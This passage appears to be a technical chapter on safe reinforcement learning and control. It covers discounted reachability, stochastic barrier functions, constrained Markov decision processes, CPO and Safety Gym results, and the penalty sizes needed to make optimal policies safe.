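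Real controllers take many more steps before a failure, so they need a $\gamma$ closer to 1. The doomed car at 20 m/s and 30 m has an exact value of −10, but if its controller acts fifty times a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted value is about +7. The car's margin only falls as it approaches the wall, so the formula reduces to a weighted average of the margins along the way, with the most weight on the early, large ones. These can therefore outweigh the crash after all. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ the value is −9.7, close to the truth. Hsu and colleagues prove that their own discounted equation, for systems that must reach a target while avoiding failure, errs only on the cautious side, and note that the earlier version for safety alone has no such guarantee.

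In practice, researchers raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *λ-Reachability* that this makes learning less stable as it becomes more accurate, because the contraction weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their method looks a random number of steps ahead, records the worst moment seen so far, and only sometimes adds the current estimate for what comes after. One parameter controls how far ahead it looks, and another keeps the update a contraction. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, it predicted falls and collisions better than the one-step method.

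El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margins and score a trajectory by the smallest value of $e^{-\lambda t} g(s_t)$, where $\lambda$ is the discount rate. This keeps the sign exact because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The discrete-time form of this rule, with a factor of 0.5 per step, gives the grid state $(2,3)$ a value of −0.25, which has the correct sign. Over an unlimited time, however, the discounted margin of every safe trajectory shrinks to zero, so all safe states get the value 0 and the table no longer shows which of them are close to the edge.

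### What the calculation costs

The classical way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space and store one value per grid point. With 100 points per state variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 values. Six variables need $10^{12}$, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A drone that can move and turn freely has twelve variables and would need $10^{24}$ values, far more than any computer can store. Ganai and colleagues write that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six dimensions, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about five. Methods that exploit special structure, for example by splitting a system into loosely connected parts, have handled up to ten dimensions in published examples.

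Sum-of-squares programming, the main alternative for finding barrier functions by computer, has a similar problem. It searches for a polynomial $h$ and proves the inequality for all states at once by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Chen and colleagues note that the resulting optimization problems grow rapidly with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomial.

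Fisac and colleagues used neural networks, which don't need a grid, to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists later work with 112 dimensions of lidar data and with camera images. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted reachability equation for cars that must avoid a collision at the last moment.

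These methods lose the proof. The contraction argument shows that a table of exact values converges, but a network only approximates the table, and a positive estimate at a single state where failure is unavoidable breaks the guarantee. Neural barrier functions have the same gap. Training enforces the inequality only at sampled states, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone still has to verify it everywhere in between. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) describes similar problems with earlier learned solutions, which either lacked deterministic guarantees or produced needlessly small sets.

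Rao and colleagues prove that their exact method, once it has converged, keeps the system safe at all times. When they use neural networks on simulated control tasks, they report "near-zero safety violations", which is a measured failure rate rather than a guarantee.

### Invariant sets from data

Both the barrier condition and the grid calculation require knowing $f$, the rule by which the system moves. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) instead start from recorded transitions in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. They look for a set with a weaker property than the kernel's: from each state in it, some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

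Their method resembles the deletion algorithm. Working backwards from the last step, it uses regression to estimate the probability of staying inside the set for the remaining steps, and subtracts an allowance for statistical error. It deletes every state whose resulting estimate is below $1-\varepsilon$ and repeats the calculation on the smaller set until no more states are deleted.

This kind of search can settle on a set that looks safe only by luck, because it keeps testing new sets on the same data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore treat the result as a candidate and test it once more on fresh, independent data. If it passes, they can certify it at a confidence level chosen in advance. They note that if the procedure uses the same data for both the search and the repeated updates, it is a practical template without this guarantee.

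The guarantee for a certified set weakens over longer periods. With $N = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a system that starts in the set stays inside for ten steps with probability at least 99%. If it does, the same guarantee applies to the next ten steps. Over a hundred such periods, the guaranteed probability falls to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The true probability may be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that.

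The proof also assumes that the designer knows a list of features such that the probability of landing in any given region is a weighted sum of them, with only the weights unknown. These features must vary smoothly with the state. Each backward step needs its own independent dataset. To keep the agent safe while it collects data, the designer must also supply an initial safe set. For continuous states, the method again lays a grid over the state space, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

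The earlier approaches compared in the same paper have requirements too. Some need a trusted recovery policy, some need a partial model of the system, and others need an initial safe region and limits on how abruptly the system can behave. Data can replace some of what the designer would need to know about $f$, but it must come from the system that the guarantee covers. If engineers record every transition on dry roads, including the fresh test data, a set that passes the test may still contain states from which a car cannot stop on a wet road.

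## Weaker promises: safety with high probability or on average

The robust safe sets described so far assume that disturbances are bounded. Engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, under which arbitrarily large disturbances are rare but possible. No bounded set is then certain to contain the system's state. The designer can require only a high probability of safety or a low average number of failures, and these two requirements permit quite different behaviour.

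### How small risks add up

Suppose a drone has to stay within a distance $L$ of the centre line of a corridor. At every step the controller can put the drone anywhere, and the wind then shifts it sideways by a random Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The controller's best strategy is to return the drone to the centre line each time. If $L = 4\sigma$, the wind still pushes the drone out with a probability of about 6 in 100,000 per step. At fifty steps a second, the drone stays inside for a little over five minutes on average. If $L = 6\sigma$, it stays inside for about 117 days on average. But for any fixed width, the risk per step never falls below some positive number, so the drone will eventually leave the corridor, however wide it is.

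If each step has an independent failure probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $N = 10{,}000$, the probability of at least one violation is about 63%. A controller that acts fifty times a second takes 10,000 steps in 200 seconds. Keeping the total risk over those 200 seconds to 1% requires a risk per step of about one in a million.

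The risk over a whole flight depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. Suppose the only cause of failure is a defective sensor, which one drone in 10,000 has and which makes that drone fail at every step. The risk is again 1 in 10,000 at each step, and it is also 1 in 10,000 over the whole flight. In general, the probability of at least one failure lies between $p$ and $Np$, depending on how strongly failures cluster in the same runs.

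A safety requirement has to specify whether its probability applies to each step or to a whole run. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if it stays in the required set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. They point out that this is stricter than requiring the same probability at each time. If failures are independent, a policy that is 99.99% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of staying safe for all of 10,000 steps.

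### Barrier functions under continuous noise

The barrier condition from the previous section limits how fast $h$ may fall. When noise acts continuously, $h$ has no definite rate of change, so the natural substitute is to require that its average rate of change be at least $-h$ wherever $h$ is positive. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) concluded that this condition keeps a system safe with probability one, for all time.

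That is false, as *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows with a simple counterexample. Let $x$ follow Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian shifts, with no control. The safe set is $x \ge 0$, and $h = x$. The average rate of change of $x$ is zero, which is at least $-h$ everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. Yet if $x$ starts at 1, the probability that it has gone below zero is about 32% by time 1 and 92% by time 100. The condition constrains the average over paths, so individual paths can still leave the safe set.

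The original proof contains a subtle error. It divides time into intervals at the moments when $h$ crosses a threshold, and establishes the claim on each interval in turn. But a Brownian path that reaches a level immediately crosses it infinitely many times, so all the intervals can collapse into a single moment and leave the rest of time uncovered. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues used the result.

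A different type, the reciprocal barrier function, grows to infinity at the edge of the set. It does guarantee safety with probability one, and So and colleagues give a new proof of this. However, the average push away from the edge has to become infinitely strong as the system approaches it. They also work out how quickly the push must grow. With noise of constant strength 1, a push of $1/\sqrt{h}$ is too weak, even though it is unbounded, while a push of $1/(2h)$ is enough. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs need to be unbounded at the safety boundary. No motor can supply unbounded input, so a real machine can't have the guarantee unless the noise dies away near the edge.

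What remains is a probability that the system stays inside for a limited time. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, design a barrier function for evaluating such probabilities. A short calculation shows where a bound can come from. Let $h$ have a maximum $H$ on the set, and let its average rate of change inside be at least $-\alpha h$. Then the average of $e^{\alpha t} h$ does not fall, if we stop each path when it reaches the edge. Stopped paths have $h = 0$, so the paths that are still inside at time $T$ must account for the whole average, and none of them has $h$ above $H$. Therefore

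$$\Pr(\text{inside until } T) \;\ge\; \frac{h(s_0)}{H}\, e^{-\alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ per second and starting at the maximum of $h$, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 90% for ten seconds and 37% for a hundred. The factor $e^{-\alpha T}$, which described how close to the edge the system might come when there was no noise, now describes how many paths might have left the safe region.

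### Seven ways to write the constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to limit risk. In all of them, the agent maximises expected return and the designer sets a limit $\xi$ on risk, measured either by a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 at each step or by the number of visits to the failure set $F$.

| What the constraint limits | Formula |
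|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $E\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le \xi$ |
| Expected visits to failure states | $E\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t \in F)\big] \le \xi$ |
| Probability of any failure | $\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \le \xi$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $E[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \xi_t$ for every $t$ |
| Total cost, with probability one | $\Pr\big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1$ |
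| Cost at each step, with probability one | $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ |
| The same with a changing limit | $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

Expected visits are a special case of expected total cost, with a cost of 1 in $F$ and 0 elsewhere. They also bound the probability of any failure. Let $N$ be the number of visits to $F$ in an episode. Whenever there is a failure $N$ is at least 1, so without discounting

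$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le E[N].$$

A limit of 0.01 expected visits therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes contain no failure. The converse does not hold, since a policy that fails in 1% of episodes and spends 500 steps in $F$ each time has 5 expected visits. If the first failure ends the episode, $N$ is at most 1, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of failure.

This bound no longer holds with discounting, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ even a certain failure at step 500 counts as only 0.0066 of a visit, which is within a limit of 0.01. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the expected discounted visits are at most $\gamma^T \delta$ for a chosen period $T$, the probability of any failure up to time $T$ is at most $\delta$. For 500 steps and a 1% risk, that limit is 0.000066.

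A constraint that holds with probability one implies the corresponding average constraint, since a quantity that never exceeds $\xi$ cannot exceed it on average. Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on the total cost into a limit on the cost of each step. The agent tracks how much of the total limit remains, and the cost of the next step must not exceed that amount. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within its limit exactly when every step obeys this rule.

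For visits to $F$, these versions differ only when the designer allows some risk, because at $\xi = 0$ they all amount to strict safety.

Brunke and colleagues rank constraints in three levels. At level III, the system satisfies the constraint at every step. At level II, it does so at each step with at least a given probability, so the risks can add up over an episode. At level I, the design only encourages the system to satisfy the constraint, through a penalty or a limit on expected total cost. Formulations that hold with probability one belong essentially to level III, and expected total cost, the most popular formulation in reinforcement learning, belongs to level I. A level I constraint can still give a stronger guarantee than a level II constraint, because a small enough limit on the expected undiscounted number of visits to unsafe states bounds the risk for the whole episode.

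### What an average budget permits

A constrained Markov decision process adds a budget for expected total cost to an ordinary decision process. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \xi.$$

Separating cost from reward removes one defect of the plain return, because once the cost budget is used up, no amount of extra reward can make up for more failures. In the delivery example, a 0.5% limit on the crash probability stays at 0.5% even if the reward for the shortcut doubles.

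But the cost is still an average over episodes. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets it, and so does a policy with none in 95% of episodes and 500 in each of the others, because $0.05 \times 500 = 25$. The difference may not matter if an unsafe step means that a robot brushes against a curtain, but the second policy is far worse if it means that the robot is pressing on someone's hand. For the bound above to guarantee that at most 1% of episodes contain any unsafe step, the designer would have to cut the budget from 25 to 0.01, and there may be no policy that meets it.

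### Learning the price of a violation

For a small problem with known transition probabilities, the budget adds one linear constraint to the occupancy measure, so linear programming still finds the best policy. That policy may have to choose at random. With a crash limit of 0.5%, the best delivery policy chooses between the shortcut and the detour by a fair coin toss on each trip, for an average reward of 8.95 per trip. The best policy without randomness always takes the detour, for a reward of 8.

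For larger problems, most algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is a price per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost $J_c$.
2. Raise the price if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under budget: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - \xi)\}$.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward, and repeat.

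In the delivery example, the two routes are equally good when the penalty $\lambda$ is 190, the break-even value from before. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta = 10{,}000$, and the agent adopts the best policy in every round. It first takes the shortcut, which exceeds the limit by 0.005, so $\lambda$ rises by 50. After four rounds $\lambda$ is 200 and the agent switches to the detour. Its crash rate is now below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 150 and the agent returns to the shortcut. It then alternates between the routes forever, with a crash rate of 1% in one round and zero in the next. The average over these alternating rounds is exactly 0.5%, which meets the limit, but no single round uses the policy the designer wanted.

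Smaller steps reduce the swings. Paternain and colleagues show that, for a sufficiently flexible class of policies, the best return under the constraint is almost exactly what the right penalty would give. The method therefore loses little in principle. However, a fixed penalty of 190 would make the routes equally good for the agent and wouldn't by itself produce the coin toss.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

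Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay near the budget, not just the last one. Their algorithm, CPO, recomputes the price from scratch at every update. Each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes in its parameters would affect return and cost.
2. Among policies close to the current one, find the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within budget. "Close" means that the average difference in action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\delta$.
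3. If no nearby policy is within budget, ignore the return and reduce the cost as fast as possible.
4. Shorten the step until estimates from the sampled data confirm that the new policy meets the conditions.

Keeping the policy close makes the predictions more reliable, and it also gives a bound on the worst possible cost after an exact update:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \xi + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

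Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from switching to the new policy's action for one step. The bound is very loose in practice. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy's discounted total can exceed 100, so the bound rules out no policy once $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.07. The theorem also assumes exact quantities, which the algorithm approximates or estimates from samples. Wachi and colleagues' table of methods lists CPO as having no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training.

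Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that were rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay in a narrower region. CPO kept the cost close to the limit almost throughout training. A version with a gradually adjusted multiplier usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. With this version, for example, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, and then its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust.

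### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Two years later, a larger test reversed the ranking. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, with 18 constrained environments. Three simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1, and the layout changes randomly each episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

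Ray and colleagues compared constrained algorithms with PPO, a standard method that optimizes only reward. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had just 2.6% of plain PPO's excess over the budget, but earned 24% of its return. CPO had 59% of plain PPO's excess and earned 78% of its return. They called CPO's poor performance surprising. One possible reason is that CPO's approximations can occasionally produce bad updates.

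Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *Safety-Gymnasium* as a successor, adding robots, tasks and camera input. They tested 16 algorithms with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The table gives results for four tasks, with reward as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the budget, so any cost above 1 is a violation.

| Task | PPO: reward / cost | PPO with multiplier: reward / cost | CPO: reward / cost |
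|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot under a speed limit | 1.00 / 38.33 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Simple robot reaching goals | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| Car reaching goals | 1.00 / 2.38 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| Car pressing buttons | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.08 / 1.75 |

Over the six speed-limit tasks, adding a multiplier to PPO cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. The navigation tasks were harder. Of the 20 that Ji and colleagues list, plain PPO exceeded the cost limit on all 20, CPO on 12 and PPO with a multiplier on 6. Some agents stayed within the limit but hardly did the task. On the button task, for example, the car trained with the multiplier earned 1% of plain PPO's reward.

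Constrained training makes agents much safer on average than training on reward alone, but it does not reliably keep even the average cost within the target. A cost of 0.39 still means an average of about ten unsafe steps per episode, and the averages don't show whether these steps are spread evenly across episodes or concentrated in a few. Researchers have since also used the benchmark for stricter methods, including a safety filter in 2025.

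### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier gives risk the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this tends to make a policy too cautious in harmless states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They replace the single budget with a constraint for every state $s$. Let $F^\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of violations that policy $\pi$ commits from $s$ onwards, which is zero exactly when the policy is safe from there. A neural network learns a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state.

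Earlier attempts at this were unstable, because raising the price in one state also changes the network's output in neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues calculate what each multiplier ought to become,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\, F^\pi(s)\},$$

and train the network to match these targets. They also add a penalty, with strength $\rho$, that grows with the square of the violation and acts at once, before the multipliers have caught up.

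On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the algorithms compared, and its training curves fluctuated much less than those of the earlier network. The learned penalties also make physical sense. When a robot approaches an obstacle faster, the high-penalty region around the obstacle expands to allow for the longer braking distance.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal policy that satisfies every constraint, but their proof assumes that the network represents the multipliers exactly and that the problem is convex in the policy, which it rarely is with neural networks. Their experiments also relax the constraint from $F^\pi(s) \le 0$ to $F^\pi(s) \le 0.1$ to keep the policy from being too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state meets this limit if the policy has a one in ten chance of a single violation at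 the next step, or is certain to commit one 230 steps later.

### When an average is the right requirement

Some harms add up. A motor can tolerate a certain number of hours above its rated temperature, and its lifetime depends on the total. The same is true of energy use and small, correctable errors. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements often have a level beyond which further reductions bring no meaningful benefit, and a budget expresses this directly.

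For the can-collecting robot, a flat battery is only a nuisance, because somebody comes to rescue it. If the office staff will accept one rescue every fifty periods, the best policy searches about 44% of the time when the charge is low and recharges otherwise. It earns an average of 1.39 per period. The policy that never needs rescuing earns 1.33, so strict safety would mean collecting fewer cans to prevent rescues the staff would accept. The policy that always searches earns 1.58 but needs a rescue every twelve periods.

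A budget can also be achievable where zero risk is not. No controller can guarantee that the drone stays in its corridor under Gaussian wind, but with $L = 4\sigma$, a controller that keeps returning to the centre line leaves the corridor less than once in 10,000 steps on average. That rate may be acceptable if leaving the corridor means a brief detour over an empty field. If it means hitting a building, the first exit ends the flight, so we should instead limit the probability that the drone ever leaves the corridor during its working life.

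## When a penalty for failure makes the best policy safe

A designer who wants no failures at all may not need a constraint or a budget. Massiani and colleagues prove that if a system is deterministic and always fails soon after leaving the viability kernel, adding a large enough penalty for failure to an ordinary reward makes every optimal policy safe. Their theorem is the best support for the claim that a dangerous agent simply had the wrong reward. The proof also shows what determines how large the penalty must be.

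### Why a finite penalty is enough

Suppose the system pays a penalty $p$ when it enters the failure set, and the run then ends with no further reward. Assume that from any state outside the kernel it fails within a time $T_f$, whatever the controller does. Let $R$ be the highest running reward available outside the kernel (assumed to be at least zero), and let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel. The argument has five steps:

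1. Outside the kernel, failure comes within $T_f$, so the discounted penalty is at least $p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}$.
2. Before it fails, the system can earn at most $R\tau(1-e^{-T_f/\tau})$. Its return from any state outside the kernel is therefore at most $R\tau(1-e^{-T_f/\tau}) - p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}$, which falls without limit as $p$ grows.
3. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so from every state in the kernel it is possible to earn at least $V_{\min}$, however large $p$ is.
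4. Raise $p$ until the bound in step 2 is below $V_{\min}$. Now take any trajectory that leaves the kernel, and compare it with one that is identical until just before the exit and then stays safe. Both earn the same up to that point, and the safe one earns more afterwards. No optimal policy therefore leaves the kernel.
5. Since the optimal policies never pay the penalty, they also have the highest original return of all safe policies.

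Setting the bound in step 2 equal to $V_{\min}$ and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^* = (R\tau - V_{\min})\, e^{T_f/\tau} - R\tau$$

Any penalty above $p^*$ works, and a smaller one may also work. In theory, a penalty far larger than necessary does no harm, because the optimal return inside the kernel no longer depends on $p$.

The exponential factor cancels the discounting of a penalty that arrives after a delay of $T_f$ seconds. Unlike the delivery vehicle's break-even penalty, the formula contains no crash probability, because leaving the kernel always leads to failure in a deterministic system.

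### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues work through an example in which the reward encourages a robot to fail. The robot drives along a shelf of length $L = 1$ at speed $v = 0.2$. It receives −1 per second on the shelf and 0 once it reaches the far end. If it drives over the near edge, it receives +1 per second while it falls, until it hits the ground after $T_f$ seconds and breaks.

With $\tau = 1$ and the robot right at the edge, driving to the far end takes five seconds and has a return of $-(1-e^{-5}) \approx -0.993$. Going over the edge has a return of $(1-e^{-T_f}) - p\,e^{-T_f}$, which is $0.632 - 0.368\,p$ for a one-second fall. Driving away is therefore better only if the penalty $p$ exceeds about 4.4. This threshold rises to about 295 for a five-second fall and about 44,000 for a ten-second fall. A longer fall is no worse for the robot, but it delays the penalty, which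 is then discounted more.

A penalty slightly below the threshold can still leave many states unsafe. With a one-second fall and no penalty, the best policy drives off the shelf from any starting point within 0.55 of the edge. A penalty of 4, which is 10% below the threshold, reduces this distance to 0.32, so almost a third of the shelf is unsafe.

As the agent looks further ahead, the threshold first falls and then rises slightly. For the one-second fall, it is about 59 at $\tau = 0.2$, 4.2 at $\tau = 1.5$ and 5.4 at $\tau = 10$. A far-sighted agent gives more weight to the breakage, but also to the low reward along the whole drive by the shelf.

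### How the rest of the reward changes the threshold

The second example is a simplified satellite. Its state is its distance from the planet and its speed towards or away from it, and a weak thruster can push it in or out. It fails if the distance drops to 1 or reaches 15. Massiani and colleagues divided the states into a grid of 401 by 301 points and computed the optimal policy for three rewards, with $\gamma = 0.6$:

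| Reward | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 for being at rest at distance 10 | 1 |
| 1 for being within 1 of distance 10, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving at a speed of 2 or more, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the first reward, the satellite cannot collect any reward on the way to a failure. It can reach the goal from every state in the kernel, so the best policy would be safe even without a penalty. The second reward also goes to satellites that pass distance 10 too fast to be saved. The third penalizes the satellite for staying safe from some states, because it has to spend time at high speed or use its thruster. The discount factor makes both problems worse, since at $\gamma = 0.6$ a penalty nine steps away counts for only 1% of its size.

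Negative rewards are risky because failure ends them. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step for as long as it runs, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Running safely forever is worth −100. If the penalty for failure is 50, failing immediately is worth −50, so the best policy is to fail at once. Designers often give a small negative reward at each step to make an agent finish quickly, which can have the same effect if the goal is far away or out of reach.

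Positive rewards inside the kernel never raise the threshold. Simulated walking robots, for instance, often receive an "alive bonus" for every time step they have not fallen over. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed this bonus from their test tasks so that the reward would not already encode safety. Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, instead of the failure itself. For the car approaching a wall, the penalty would apply as soon as the remaining distance drops below the stopping distance. That makes $T_f$ zero, but the designer then has to know where the kernel ends.

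### Choosing a penalty without knowing the kernel

The formula for $p^*$ has the same difficulty, because $V_{\min}$ is a minimum over the kernel. Thomas and colleagues give a cruder bound that avoids this. In their version, the agent receives $-C$ at every step after a failure, forever. The rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and once failure is unavoidable it comes within $H$ steps. An unsafe action then earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, while a safe action can always be followed by at least $r_{\min}$ per step. The safe action is better if

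$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

Suppose the car's speed never exceeds 20 m/s and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². A car that can no longer stop in time hits the wall within four seconds, or 200 steps at fifty steps a second. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 6.5 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 650. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 1.4 billion per step. The designer needs only the range of the rewards and the longest time to failure, and can work out both without mapping the kernel.

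Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this bound. It learns a model of the system, uses it to look ten steps ahead, and recalculates $C$ from the rewards seen so far. Their theorem requires a model whose set of predicted next states always includes the true one, and an agent that plans for the worst of those states. In practice they averaged over the predictions, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated robots, the algorithm had far fewer violations than several other safe learning methods and earned comparable returns, but it did not avoid violations entirely.

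In some systems, an unavoidable failure can take arbitrarily long to happen. In a common model of a walking robot, for example, the closer the robot is to the edge of the kernel, the more steps it can take before an unavoidable fall. Massiani and colleagues note that in continuous time their assumption conflicts with Lipschitz dynamics, the usual assumption that nearby states move in similar ways. They argue that the model is wrong on this point, since real robots and people do not stagger on indefinitely. On a finite grid, the time to an unavoidable failure always has an upper limit.

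### When the designer allows some risk

The theorem covers only zero risk. Massiani and colleagues show what happens when some risk is allowed, using a system with two actions. One action keeps the system in a safe state and earns nothing, while the other earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. Suppose the system chooses once, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.1$, and the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01. A policy that takes the risky action with probability $\theta$ has a risk of $0.1\,\theta$, so the best permitted policy takes it 10% of the time.

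With a penalty $p$, the expected return is $\theta(1 - 0.1\,p)$. The best policy always fails if $p$ is below 10 and never fails if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, every $\theta$ gives a return of zero, so the policy that always fails is as good as the one the designer wanted, and no value of $p$ makes $\theta = 0.1$ the only best policy.

This is consistent with the duality theorems for constrained Markov decision processes, which show only that, with the right penalty, the best policy that satisfies the constraint is among the optimal policies for the penalized problem. Requiring zero risk is a special case because it amounts to allowing only safe actions, which leaves an ordinary decision problem that always has a deterministic optimal policy.

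### When no policy can rule out failure

In a random environment, the kernel may be empty, and then every policy sometimes incurs the penalty. Raising the penalty without limit does not help in that case. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case constraint, shows that in the limit of ever larger penalties, the optimal policy obeys the constraint with certainty if at least one policy can. If none can, every policy's return goes to minus infinity, so the limiting objective can't rank them.

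*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a weaker notion of safety, in which a policy is safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure from every state. If no policy can crash in fewer than 30% of episodes, a policy that crashes in 30% is safe in this sense. The paper considers only tasks in which every episode ends in a goal or an unsafe state. Without that condition, the definition might not distinguish between policies. Under Gaussian wind, for example, every controller eventually lets the drone out of its corridor, so every controller would count as safe.

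Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time until an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. The threshold is

$$p > (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step. The reasoning is short. A less safe policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in other rewards, and somewhere it fails more often by at least $C$. If $p\,C$ is larger than the possible gain, the extra failures cost more than they earn.

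In the paper's example, the goal is two steps from the start, the unsafe state is one step away, and every step costs 1. Without an extra penalty, the best policy goes straight to the unsafe state because that ends the episode sooner. When the actions always work, $D = 2$ and $C = 1$, so any penalty above 2 makes the best policy safe. When each action has a 40% chance of having the opposite effect at the start, $C$ falls to 0.2, so $1/C$ rises from 1 to 5.

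The theorem needs two corrections. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define $C$ as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, which is zero whenever two policies are equally safe, such as two safe routes to the same goal. The argument still works if $C$ compares only policies that differ in safety. They also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe in every task, which is too strong because an agent next to its goal and far from any hazard needs no penalty.

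Calculating $D$ and $C$ exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the practical algorithm assumes $C = 1$ and uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with minus this gap. In a small grid with lava, where a random action sometimes replaced the chosen one, the learned penalty grew as the environment became more random. In a Safety Gym task modified so that any collision ended the episode, an agent trained with this penalty failed much less often than an unconstrained baseline, a Lagrangian method and CPO, but it also earned a lower return.

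### Random policies and distance from danger

Many popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, give the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus in each state is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ called the temperature. The optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value. This probability is never zero, so the policy can still take any unsafe action, however large the penalty.

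Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that penalties still give a weaker guarantee of safety. A large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action, is completely safe. Engineers often deploy the mode after training anyway.

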